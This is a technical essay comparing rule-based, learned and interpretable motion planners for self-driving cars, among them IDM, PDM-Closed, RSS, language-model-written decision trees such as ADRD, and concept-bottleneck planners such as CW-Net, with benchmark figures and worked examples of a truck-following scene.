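Anyone can trace where this number comes from. If the truck were also travelling at 30 metres per second, the desired gap would be 50 metres and the braking only 0.9, so most of the braking is a response to the closing speed. At these speeds, the model would have started braking much earlier, when the truck was about 200 metres away.

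Even a formula this short can have effects its users don't expect. An engineer who wants stronger acceleration might raise *a* to 1.5, but *a* also appears in the braking part, so the car would now brake at 8.4 behind the truck. The formula also describes only a single lane, so it can never make the car overtake.

### Fifteen candidate paths

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that any single preferred speed made an IDM car either too aggressive or too slow. Their rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, tries several and compares the results:

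1. It searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route and takes their centreline.
2. It predicts the movement of other road users by assuming that they keep their present speed and direction.
3. It runs the IDM with five preferred speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit. It does this along the centreline and along lines one metre to either side, which gives 15 candidate paths.
4. It simulates four seconds of driving for each candidate, including the controller's deviations from the path.
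5. It scores the results for compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort, and picks the highest. If even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

An engineer can list all 15 candidates with their scores, which answers "why did you not do Y?" for each of the 14 that lost. In the truck scene, the full explanation for staying behind the truck is that no candidate overtakes, because PDM-Closed does not change lanes and a shift of one metre is not enough to pass a truck.

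Dauner and colleagues tested PDM-Closed on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. A planner gets up to 100 points in each 15-second scenario for progress, comfort and keeping clear of other vehicles, and usually gets zero if it causes a collision. On Val14, a set of 1,118 scenarios, with traffic that reacts to the car, PDM-Closed scored 92, the plain IDM scored 77, and the best of three earlier learned planners scored 72. When PDM-Closed ran without predicting how other road users would move, its score fell to 86.

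The open-loop ranking was almost the reverse. A small network that received only the centreline and the car's own motion, with no information about other vehicles, scored 86 at matching the human driver's path, while PDM-Closed scored 42. The same network scored 54 when it had to drive.

The simulator may have favoured PDM-Closed. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, warns that the simulator's reactive traffic also follows a version of the IDM. But PDM-Closed scored 93 when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, so the shared model cannot be the main explanation. A more serious concern is that PDM-Closed's scoring function closely resembles the benchmark's. PDM-Closed also received a detailed map and the exact positions of all objects, which no car on the road has.

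### Against the learned planners of 2025 and 2026

Learned planners have improved since then. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) compares several from 2025 with PDM-Closed. The comparison includes interPlan, a set of 80 unusual scenarios with obstacles such as crashed cars, roadworks and jaywalkers.

| Planner | Type | Val14, replayed traffic | Val14, reactive traffic | interPlan |
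|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules | 75.6 | 77.3 | 31.2 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 89.9 | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 91.2 | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned | not given | 93.8 | not given |
| FlowDrive\* | Learned, with a selection step | 94.8 | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | PDM-Closed and FlowDrive\* combined | 95.6 | 94.2 | 54.1 |

Only one of the three purely learned planners, GIGAFLOW, beats PDM-Closed, the 2023 rule-based planner, on Val14. PDM-Closed compares less well on harder tests. On Test14-hard with replayed traffic, it scores 65 and Diffusion Planner scores 76, although *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) points out that the test's scenarios were chosen because PDM-Closed does poorly on them. Across six nuPlan settings, the learned planner in *ExecDiffuser* (2026) averages 85.6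 and PDM-Closed 84.5. Learned planners have caught up on this benchmark, and the best are slightly ahead.

A small gain in these scores may not mean better driving. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) compares two versions of a learned planner called Plan-R1. Reinforcement learning raised the planner's score but also raised its peaks in jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), which passengers feel as jolts.

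The highest scores in the table come from letting a network propose trajectories and then applying readable rules to them. The planner in *MISTY* (2026) also uses a selection step inspired by PDM-Closed. Mosaic takes one proposal from PDM-Closed and one from FlowDrive\* and rejects any that would cause a collision within two seconds. It then scores the survivors with a formula whose weights are 7 for time to collision, 5 for progress and 2 for comfort. If both proposals fail, the car brakes hard. Here is how the formula might work in the truck scene, with invented scores for progress, time to collision and comfort:

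| Proposal | Progress | Time to collision | Comfort | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the truck | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| Pull out ahead of the faster car | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

Anyone can see why the car stays in its lane, and that halving the weight on time to collision would reverse the decision, since staying would then score 0.90 and pulling out 0.93. When Le Large and colleagues halved and doubled the weights for time to collision and progress, the Val14 score changed by at most 0.33 points. A benchmark average may therefore be little help in choosing the right weights, even when they decide an individual manoeuvre.

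Removing the collision check raised the number of collisions the car caused from 16 to 40. But the readable part of Mosaic explains only the choice between two proposals, not why the learned planner's network proposed its trajectory. Mosaic chose the learned planner's trajectory in about 71% of time steps, mostly because the two proposals tied and the designers had made that planner the default.

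### Rules with imperfect perception

Look tested whether hand-written planners depend on perfect information. He left the perception of UniAD, an end-to-end model, unchanged and replaced its learned planner with each of sixteen textbook methods. These planners had no detailed map, and he did not tune them for HUGSIM, the test simulator, which generates realistic camera images.

Nine of the sixteen planners scored higher than UniAD's own. The best scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's. It searches for a path around standing obstacles, then calculates the steering and acceleration that minimise a written cost function. In 80 scenarios with a standing car, UniAD's planner hit the car 31 times and the textbook planner hit it 13 times, using the same perception. Many of UniAD's crashes were therefore planning failures, which an engineer could only have established by swapping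 the planner.

The result does not show that rules work better in general. Seven textbook planners scored lower than UniAD's planner, some because they drove too slowly to get far, and the best textbook planner had no advantage against cars that steered straight at it. A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. The winning textbook planner is also less readable than the IDM. A person can understand each term of its cost function but could not work out by hand which trajectory minimises the total.

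### A minimum gap around any planner

Engineers can also write rules only for what the car must never do, and leave everything else to any planner. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed such rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They argued that test driving alone could not prove a car safe enough, because showing that it causes less than one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

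RSS puts five common-sense rules into mathematics. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where visibility is limited, and must avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another. For the first rule, the minimum gap is

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*A*ρ² + (*v* + *A*ρ)² / (2*B*) − *u*² / (2*F*)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the car's speed, *u* is the speed of the vehicle ahead and ρ is the car's response time. The formula assumes the worst. The vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it is expected to, *F*, while the car accelerates at its maximum, *A*, until it responds, and then brakes at only its guaranteed minimum, *B*.

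With a response time of half a second and *A* = 2, *B* = 4 and *F* = 8 metres per second squared, the self-driving car covers about 15 metres before it starts to brake and another 120 while braking. The truck stops in 39 metres, so the minimum gap is 96 metres. A car only 40 metres behind is in what RSS defines as a dangerous situation. After its response time, it must brake at 4 metres per second squared or more until the gap is safe again.

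This is much stronger than the 0.3 needed if the truck keeps its speed, because RSS allows for the truck braking suddenly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always responds this way never hits the vehicle ahead, provided that vehicle does not brake harder than *F* or reverse. The car must also measure the speeds and the gap correctly, or it may respond too late.

The answer depends heavily on the settings. If the self-driving car could guarantee braking at 8 instead of 4, the minimum gap would be 36 metres and the same position would be safe. If *F* were infinite, the car would have to treat the moving truck as a wall and stay 135 metres back, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values, since the formula makes disagreement about caution explicit but doesn't resolve it.

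*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as a control envelope. At a safe distance, the planner, which can be a neural network, may choose any acceleration within the car's limits. At an unsafe distance, the car must carry out a set response. According to *ScenePilot* (2026), RSS is widely adopted, but its distances are intentionally conservative. Like a shield, RSS explains only its own interventions, not the planner's other choices.

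### A language model as the author

Experts had to write and tune all of these rules. In June 2025, Zeng and colleagues handed that work to o3-mini, a language model from OpenAI. Their system, ADRD, gives the model three roles and has it improve a decision tree over many rounds:

1. The system describes the road, the vehicles and the traffic rules in text.
2. As planner, the model writes driving tactics in ordinary language, each with a name, a condition, a priority and a list of steps. One tactic applies when the vehicle ahead is too close and the gap is shrinking fast. The car should check for room on the left, or on the right if it is already in the leftmost lane, change lane if that is safe, and otherwise slow down.
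3. As coder, the model turns the tactics into a Python function that contains the decision tree. The function receives the positions and speeds of the vehicles and returns one of five actions: keep going, speed up, slow down, move left or move right.
4. The function drives in a simulator until the car crashes or time runs out.
5. After a crash, the model acts as summarizer. It receives the vehicles' recent movements, the tactics and the code, judges whether the tactic or the code was at fault, and sends advice to the planner or the coder for the next round.

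As in DAgger, later versions learn from situations that earlier versions reached. A person can intervene at any point, for example by asking for a conservative or aggressive style. The choice of style also changes the size of the tree.

ADRD produces two readable accounts of the policy, the tactics and the code, but only the code drives the car. The two can differ, so the summarizer has to check for coding errors, and an engineer who wants to know what the car will do should read the code. For example, a tactic that tells the car to check the left lane is a plausible explanation of a lane change, but it is faithful only if the code performs that check.

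### How well ADRD drives

Zeng and colleagues compared ADRD with two other driving systems in highway-env, a simple motorway simulator. One, DiLu, uses a language model to make every decision and gives it similar past situations for reference. The other is a small neural network trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The table shows the mean safe driving time over 20 random runs.

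| Traffic | ADRD | DiLu | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 4 lanes | 25.15 s | 23.00 s | 10.90 s |
| Hard, 5 lanes | 16.75 s | 16.00 s | 8.60 s |
| Extreme, 6 lanes | 13.55 s | 10.10 s | 5.50 s |

ADRD outperforms DiLu by 9% in normal traffic, 5% in hard traffic and 34% in extreme traffic. With 20 runs each and no measure of how much the results varied, the two smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

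The difference in decision time is far more convincing. ADRD's function takes less than a microsecond, while DiLu needs between 12 and 14 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a real car would travel about 430 metres during one of DiLu's slower decisions. ADRD avoids this delay because it uses the language model only before the car sets off. PPO's network takes 0.2 milliseconds, which is also easily fast enough for a simulator that needs one decision per second, so speed is no practical reason to prefer ADRD to a neural network.

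The test also covered only one kind of simulated motorway, and every driver received exact positions and speeds. The car had five speed settings between 20 and 40 metres per second. A single "slow down" took it from 30 to 25, exactly the truck's speed, which made the truck scene unusually easy. The car could never go below 20 (72 km/h), and the language model was told that braking was impossible, so the results don't show whether any driver could stop for a traffic jam. A mean of 13.55 seconds in extreme traffic is also far from acceptable for a real car.

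The reinforcement learning baseline was weak too. PPO trained for only 90,000 steps, or 25 hours of simulated driving at one decision per second. Its poor result after such a short run cannot show the limits of reinforcement learning, although Zeng and colleagues take it as a sign of them. GIGAFLOW learned entirely by reinforcement learning in simulation and beats PDM-Closed on reactive Val14.

ADRD should have been compared with something like the extension of the IDM that Dauner and colleagues mention, which changes lanes on motorways. Without this comparison, the most useful one, the experiment shows that a language model can write a working, readable driving policy, but not that it writes a better one than an engineer would.

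### Programs that write driving code in 2026

A later system, *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), addresses one of these weaknesses, ADRD's restriction to a single motorway. The language model GPT-5.2 writes Python policies for CARLA, a more detailed simulator with city streets, pedestrians and traffic lights. It also writes the test environments, and each new one is meant to be harder for the existing policies.

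To keep old skills, COvolve retains many policies and calculates how often to use each, so that the mixture does as well as possible in its worst environment. At the start of each drive, it picks one policy at random with these probabilities. An engineer can read the program used for a given drive, but must read every program in the mixture to predict the next drive.

In *REINS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes separate if-then rules for the same five actions as ADRD. The rules turn vague advice such as "keep a safe distance" into conditions on measured quantities, with many of the thresholds taken from driving data. During driving, the system looks up rules that fit the scene. If none fits well enough, it prompts the language model for a new one, simulates the consequences and stores the rule if it passes. Cui and colleagues report nearly 50% fewer collisions and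 decision times of 1.9 to 4.6 milliseconds. A call to the language model takes seconds, however, which delays new rules in unfamiliar scenes.

Each stored rule is readable, but an engineer could read every rule that applied to the truck scene and still not know which action the system would choose. A neural network scores how relevant each rule is and how strongly it favours an action, and the system then combines the scores. Two rules that each score 0.5 for slowing down give 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which outranks a single rule that scores 0.7 for changing lane. A learned model of traffic then predicts the outcomes of the highest-scoring actions before the system picks one.

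Some evidence suggests that using readable code can reduce performance. In *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model repeatedly rewrote control programs and kept the best. The programs earned a lower average reward than neural networks but did better on safety-critical measures. The study was about control in general, so it is only indirect evidence about driving.

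In *CodeWAM*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use code only to calculate how the car would move under each candidate plan, given its current speed, acceleration and rate of turn. A neural network predicts how the plan would affect the surroundings. Chen, Wang and colleagues argue that this part can only be learned from data, because whether another driver will yield depends on intentions. In the truck scene, the program would calculate how sharply the car would have to turn to reach the left lane, and the network would estimate that the faster car leaves enough room.

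## Where readable policies fall short: missing inputs, missing meaning and size

The best-known argument for readable models comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that people should build interpretable models for such decisions instead of using black boxes and explaining them afterwards. Her examples come mostly from criminal justice and medicine, where the input is often a table of facts about a person. The argument is harder to apply to a self-driving car, which starts from video.

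### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin is mainly concerned with explanations produced by a second, simpler model that copies the black box. She argues that such a copy cannot be perfectly faithful, because it would then compute the same thing as the original, and nobody would need the original. A copy that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. For a planner that makes ten decisions a second, such a copy would give an average of one wrong explanation every second.

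A copy made to explain a model can match all of its predictions and still give false reasons for them. One of Rudin's examples is software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Age and criminal record correlate with race in the data, so a copy that uses race can match the predictions of a model that never uses it. The defendant would then be told, falsely, that the model used race.

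The argument is weaker against explanations that describe only part of a model's behavior. "Without the truck, the car would have kept its speed" can be exactly true of a black box. Rudin objects that several changes might reverse a decision, and that the user may not be told the most useful one. This matters more to someone who has been refused a loan and wants the easiest way to qualify than to a crash investigator who wants to know whether the car responded to the truck.

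Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must perform worse than black boxes, which is the usual reason people accept black boxes. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 factors as input. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate. Rudin suggests that when data is limited, many different models often have nearly the same accuracy, and that a large set of such models probably includes a simple one. She proposes considering a ban on black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well.

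Simulated driving gives her some support. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* reports a test of ICCTs, the trees trained directly by reinforcement learning, in a simulation of Interstate 94 in Michigan. The car had to enter by one ramp and exit by a later one. A tree with four leaves averaged 911 points over ten runs, while the best of three neural networks averaged 907. That tree attempted no unsafe lane changes, but the four other trees in the test attempted between 7 and 30, so a small tree is not necessarily a good one.

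Rudin limits her claim about performance mainly to structured data with meaningful features. The Interstate 94 trees took this kind of data as input. It consisted of 19 numbers: the car's progress, speed and lane, plus the distance and speed of the nearest vehicle ahead and behind in each of four lanes. The simulator supplied these numbers, but on a real road a perception system would have to work them out.

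### The black box moves upstream

A readable driving policy usually depends on a neural network to turn camera images into features. A decision tree could in principle read the images directly, but one high-definition colour frame contains about 6.2 million numbers, and a test such as "is the red value of this pixel above 90?" means nothing by itself. Rudin accepts that it makes no sense to use only a few features when those features are pixels, and that the choice of algorithm affects performance on raw images.

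Rudin proposes making the image network itself more interpretable. She describes one that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of its training photographs, such as the typical head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network adds up the similarities for each species and picks the species with the highest total, so it calculates its answer directly from these comparisons. Rudin reports that it is roughly as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. A perception system could similarly support the label "truck" by showing rear doors from its training images of trucks.

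However, the network also learns what counts as similar, so a person still can't see why it matched a particular patch with a truck. Naming the bird in a photograph is also much easier than finding every road user in a video. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) instead builds a decision tree from concepts extracted from an image network. The tree performed well with 15 or more concepts, but it explains the network's decisions rather than replacing the network.

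A more practical reply is that perception outputs are factual claims, so engineers can check them without understanding the network. If the network detects a truck 40 metres ahead, a separate measurement can show whether that is right. No comparable measurement shows whether the car should have overtaken, so it makes sense to use the readable policy for such judgements. A log of the tree's inputs also lets an investigator distinguish a perception error from a bad rule.

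The measurements and the log do not help when the policy has no input for something. Neural planners can have this gap too, and one had no input for cyclists. But with a tree, anyone can read the list of inputs and notice what is missing.

### A hand signal and a ball

Suppose a police officer at a junction holds up a palm to stop traffic, although the light is green. The trees in ADRD, the system in which a language model writes the policy, receive features such as the number and width of lanes and the positions and speeds of vehicles. They have no input for the officer's gesture. Even if a tree received the position and speed of every object, the officer would appear in its inputs only as a stationary object 20 metres ahead. The tree might stop the car because the officer was in the way, but it would also keep the car stopped when the officer waved it through.

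The missing rules are short:

- If an officer is signalling this car to stop, stop.
- If an officer is signalling this car to go, go when the path is clear, whatever the light shows.
- Otherwise, obey the light.

The tree's conditions are hard to evaluate. A network elsewhere in the software must first recognise that the person is directing traffic rather than hailing a taxi, interpret the gesture, and work out that it applies to this car, which leaves the tree little to decide.

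A policy can have accurate measurements of a ball's position and speed and still miss the danger. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a ball rolls out from between parked cars, 25 metres ahead, at 3 metres per second. The ball crosses the 3.5-metre lane in 1.2 seconds, and the car reaches that point after 1.8 seconds. A decision tree that compares only these times keeps the car at the same speed. A human driver brakes, because a child may be running after the ball. With a response time of half a second and braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car that reacts to the ball stops after 19 metres. If it reacts only to a child who appears a second later, it needs 33 metres, which is too far. To brake for the ball, the tree would need an input that identifies the object and, ideally, another that indicates that the parked cars hide the pavement behind them.

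Engineers can, however, write a rule about the hidden pavement without giving the policy a general understanding of balls. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires care where visibility is limited, so a car that follows it may have slowed down before any ball appears. Engineers can list many such situations in advance, but only those they think of. A human driver who sees a mattress working loose on the roof of the truck will keep back without having learned a rule about mattresses.

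Zeng and colleagues say that "weak semantic understanding", or a poor grasp of what things in the scene mean, limited the explanations from earlier decision trees and imitation learning. They present language models as a remedy. In ADRD, the language model helps only while it is writing the rules. It may have learned that children run after balls, but it can't write a working rule about balls if the code receives no information about them. A language model that interprets the scene during the drive could supply this meaning, but the policy would then no longer be readable.

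A precisely defined input can also make a tree hard to follow. In *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Polenciuc (2025) trained trees to control simulated robots that walk, run or hop. Each tree received the robot's state and a target for the reward still to be collected in that run. The target changed with every reward, so the same posture could lead to different movements at different times. In one series of runs, lowering only the starting target from 0.90 to 0.85 reduced a tree's score from 114 to 59. To explain a single movement, an auditor would have to reconstruct all the rewards up to that point.

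Polenciuc concludes that a simple structure alone does not make a model transparent in practice. The tree in that example was not simple, with a depth limit of 30, so the experiment does not show that small trees behave as erratically. Ordinary driving policies also do not need a reward target. But the reasoning applies to a tree of any size, because nobody can trace a path through it without knowing the value of every input along the way.

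### How large a tree people can follow

Each special case engineers add makes a tree larger. Zeng and colleagues used ADRD to generate policies for an aggressive driving style on a four-lane motorway and measured the resulting trees at three traffic densities.

| Size of the tree | Low density (0.75) | Medium density (1.00) | High density (1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 49 | 61 | 65 |
| Branches | 56 | 60 | 68 |
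| Depth | 10 | 12 | 34 |

Even the "high" density is below the 2.00 they call normal in their driving tests. They attribute the growth to the finer distinctions an aggressive driver must make in denser traffic. They report only one tree for each density, so chance differences in what the language model wrote may also have contributed.

Between medium and high density, the tree gains only four nodes, but its depth almost triples. More than half of the nodes in the deepest tree must therefore lie on a single path. The policies may not all strictly be trees. A tree has exactly one fewer branch than it has nodes, and only the medium-density policy meets this condition. The other two may be flow charts in which separate paths rejoin.

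Each condition in such a policy may be easy to understand, but someone predicting the car's next action may have to evaluate 34 of them in order without a mistake. With a 1% chance of error at each condition, the person goes wrong in 29% of these cases, compared with 10% at a depth of 10. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) describes this change in the same terms as Lipton, calling a small tree simulatable, a larger one only decomposable, and a very large one with complex features neither. Writing the policy as a sentence doesn't solve the problem, because some trees of depth 34 don't fit into a rule with 34 clauses, although *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025) shows that every such rule fits into a tree of that depth.

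Researchers have tested people only on much smaller trees. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. They measured how quickly and accurately people did tasks such as classifying a case or explaining a classification. The depth to which a person had to read the tree to answer, which ranged from one to seven levels, mattered most. This suggests that ADRD's increase in depth from 12 to 34 hinders readers much more than its four extra nodes.

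*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* reports a study in which 34 people worked out the acceleration and lane change that different driving policies would produce. They were more accurate and faster with an ICCT than with a neural network, and a written version of the tree worked about as well as the diagram. Accuracy was highest on the first of three attempts, perhaps because people became tired or because the later scenes contained more cars. The paper's Interstate 94 trees had at most eight leaves. A neural network is an easy baseline to beat, since nobody would normally calculate its output by hand.

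*Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023) reports a larger study, in which 231 people watched clips of a simulated motorway car and predicted what it would do next. They answered four questions without an explanation and then again with a tree, a program or one of two text versions. People got an estimated 1.1 to 1.3 more questions right with the tree than with text, but rated simplified text as more useful. However, people with little computing experience improved more with simplified text than with the tree. This is hard to reconcile with the tree's overall advantage, because only 46 participants reported any computing experience.

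These trees were also small. Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2021) report in an earlier account of the study, *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, that the trees came from a collection built on a template with four levels and 15 boxes. They kept the template small to limit the mental effort of filling it in.

The experiments therefore support trees with around ten leaves and questions that require reading up to about seven levels. They do not establish an upper limit, because none of them tested trees nearly as deep as ADRD's deepest. Rudin cites the common estimate that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two, and *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) applies a similar limit of five to nine to the length of an explanation. A reader can trace a longer path by ticking off each test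 with a pencil, so such limits matter more for understanding the whole policy than for following one decision. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for non-experts, several participants saw no need to show even a tree with two features and two layers on the first screen.

### Keeping the tree small, or showing only part of it

Limiting a tree to a readable size can greatly lower its score. Polenciuc assumed that people can manage trees with up to five levels or 32 leaves. Across nine sets of robot recordings, trees of this size averaged 10.7 points. Much larger single trees averaged 63.6, and a combination of 1,000 trees, which nobody could read as a whole, averaged 76.8.

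The four-leaf tree on Interstate 94 had no such loss. It had formulas at its leaves and learned by driving, while the robot trees had fixed outputs and learned only from recordings. Its task was also easier, with 19 clear inputs and only two outputs. Rudin's claim that interpretability often reduces accuracy only slightly therefore needs testing separately for each driving task.

Rudin puts some of the blame for oversized trees on the algorithms that grow them. CART, for instance, may use 200 conditions where 5 would be just as accurate. She recommends searching for the model that minimises

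share of wrong decisions + λ × size

where λ is the accuracy that the designer will give up to remove one condition. If λ is 0.01, a condition stays only if it prevents errors in at least 1% of the training examples. In driving, this could remove exactly the rules that matter most. If a ball rolls into the road in one scene out of 100,000, a rule about balls could never meet that standard. Engineers would have to weight errors by their consequences, as VIPER does, and might have to accept a larger tree.

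Designers could also keep the large tree and show people only the part that applies to the current case. Participants in *EUCA* suggested marking their own case on its branch. The display in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), a study with a simulated self-driving car, coloured true checks blue and false ones red.

Rudin describes a kind of model that suits this approach, a list of alternative reasons for one action. A car might brake if the truck is close and the gap is shrinking fast, if an officer signals it to stop, or if a ball rolls out from behind parked cars. The list could contain hundreds of reasons, but any one that is true fully explains why the car braked.

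If the car failed to brake, however, an investigator has to establish that every reason on the list was false. Rudin's example of a bank that refuses loans avoids this problem because she assumes that the bank need not justify the loans it grants. But after a crash, the failure to brake may be what needs explaining. Software can check hundreds of conditions almost instantly, and *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* points out that the time needed to verify a tree grows only in proportion to its size. An engineer or investigator with such software can therefore get exact answers from a tree far too large for a passenger to read.

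## Making a neural planner decide through named concepts

Keeping a decision tree small enough to read can greatly reduce its performance, so some engineers keep the neural planner and add a concept layer. This layer produces scores for named concepts such as "close to cyclist", and the rest of the planner works from those scores.

### Concept layers

Researchers call a network with such a layer a concept bottleneck model. MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* gives the example of a bird-identification model that first scores concepts such as "yellow legs" and "blue wings", then uses those scores to recognise a barn swallow.

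In a concept bottleneck, the image can affect the answer only through the concept scores. A network could instead calculate a score for "yellow legs" on a side branch that has no effect on its answer. That score might be accurate, but it would be a post-hoc explanation of the answer.

Experts usually choose the concepts in advance, so they may leave out one the task needs. Antonio De Santis and his colleagues instead extract concepts from a network that has already learned the task. One model picks out the features most relevant to the network's predictions, and a language model describes them in plain words and labels the training images. On tasks such as identifying bird species and skin lesions, the method was more accurate than other concept bottleneck models but less accurate than black-box models.

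*Driving Through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues, 2024) applied concept layers to driving. Its model turns a sequence of road scenes into concept scores and predicts control commands, such as steering, from them. The model performed about as well as a version that used unnamed visual features.

They propose using the scores to find out why a driver's behaviour changes. Suppose a driver who normally stays 40 metres behind a truck drops back to 60. If the concept scores change at the same moment, something on the road probably prompted it; otherwise, the driver may now prefer a larger gap. This inference depends on a complete list of concepts. If no concept covers loose loads, a driver who drops back because a mattress is working loose on the truck would seem to have changed preference.

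### How the Concept-Wrapper Network chooses a trajectory

Unlike the model of Echterhoff and colleagues, which predicts commands, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) has chosen the path of a real car. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues developed CW-Net at MIT and Motional, which builds robotaxis, and described it in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024). The final version appeared in *Nature* in September 2026.

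They started with an existing black-box planner, which works in four steps:

1. A scene encoder, *H*, turns the road users that perception has detected, the map and the route into a list of numbers, *h*.
2. A trajectory generator, *G*, proposes a set of candidate trajectories, τ₁ to τₖ.
3. Another encoder, *E*, combines *h* with each candidate. The result is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents that trajectory in that scene.
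4. A reward layer, *R*, turns each embedding into a single number, which is higher the more the trajectory resembles human driving. The car follows the candidate with the highest reward.

This planner learned from 80 hours of expert driving through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour, so designers don't have to write one.

CW-Net replaces *R* with two new parts. A concept classifier, *C*, turns each embedding into a set of concept scores, and a new reward layer, *R*′, calculates the reward from those scores alone:

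*r*′ᵢ = *R*′(*C*(*E*(*h*, τᵢ)))

The car follows the candidate τᵢ with the largest *r*′ᵢ.

The new parts train together. The classifier learns to reproduce labels for the type of scenario, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and the reward layer learns to prefer the trajectory that the black-box planner would have chosen. According to MIT News, the classifier learned from 130 million example scenes. This training does not change *H*, *G* and *E*, so engineers can add concepts to a finished planner without retraining it from scratch.

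A disagreement with the original planner does not make CW-Net's explanation wrong, just as it does not for a copied tree that does the driving. However, concepts play no part in proposing the candidate trajectories, so if the trajectory generator never proposes a lane change, the concept scores cannot show why.

### Three candidates and two concepts

Suppose the planner in the truck scene has three candidates and two concepts, "slow vehicle ahead" and "close to another vehicle". Suppose also that the new reward layer has learned a simple formula:

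*r*′ = −("slow vehicle ahead") − 2 × ("close to another vehicle")

Here are some invented scores:

| Candidate | "Slow vehicle ahead" | "Close to another vehicle" | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 3 | 2 | −3 − 4 = −7 |
| Slow down | 1 | 1 | −1 − 2 = −3 |
| Change lane | −2 | 3 | 2 − 6 = −4 |

The car slows down. Each candidate trajectory has its own scores because the embedding describes both the trajectory and the scene. Changing lanes avoids the truck but brings the car close to the faster car on the left.

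The dashboard in Kenny and colleagues' test car showed the scores for the chosen trajectory only, as percentages. A common way to convert a raw score *c* is 1 / (1 + e^(−*c*)), which would give 73% for both concepts here. The car stayed in its lane because the closeness score in the bottom row is 3, but the dashboard would not show that row. If the left lane were empty and this score fell to 1, changing lane would earn 2 − 2 = 0 and be chosen. A driver who sees only the dashboard therefore can't tell why the car didn't change lane, though an engineer with the whole table can.

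A concept can also have a high percentage without influencing the choice. Adding 4 to "close to another vehicle" in every row would raise the dashboard reading to 99%. It would also lower all three rewards by 8, so the car would still slow down.

### Accurate driving, inaccurate concepts

Kenny and colleagues first tested CW-Net on nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded driving. CW-Net's closed-loop scores differed from those of the original black-box planner by less than 1% on every measure. The original planner was competitive with the top entries in the nuPlan challenge, although somewhat weak at starting from a standstill.

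The concept scores were much less accurate. The 2024 preprint reports an average recall of 77% and an average precision of 23% on data held back from training. Recall is the share of real cases that the classifier detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. If the concept of approaching a stopped vehicle had these averages, the classifier would correctly detect 77 of 100 real approaches and make about 258 false detections.

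High precision is hard to achieve for rare situations because even a modest false-alarm rate adds up over many ordinary scenes. Still, a driver who believed these detections would usually be wrong. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the supplementary results of the *Nature* version also show classification errors.

### Three tests with a robotaxi

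Kenny and colleagues then installed CW-Net on a Motional robotaxi and tested it on a closed course and a private lot, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. The team used an earlier, experimental version of Motional's planner that had notable gaps, according to *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026). Tomov, an engineer at Motional, is one of the CW-Net paper's two senior authors.

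**Parked cars.** The robotaxi repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the dashboard showed a high score for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. When the driver manually moved the robotaxi away from them and switched self-driving back on, the score fell and the robotaxi drove off.

This supports the dashboard's explanation, but moving the parked cars would have been a better test, because moving the robotaxi also changed its position relative to the zone. The test also used a variant of CW-Net in which the concepts are not used to choose the trajectory, so the explanation that proved useful here was post-hoc.

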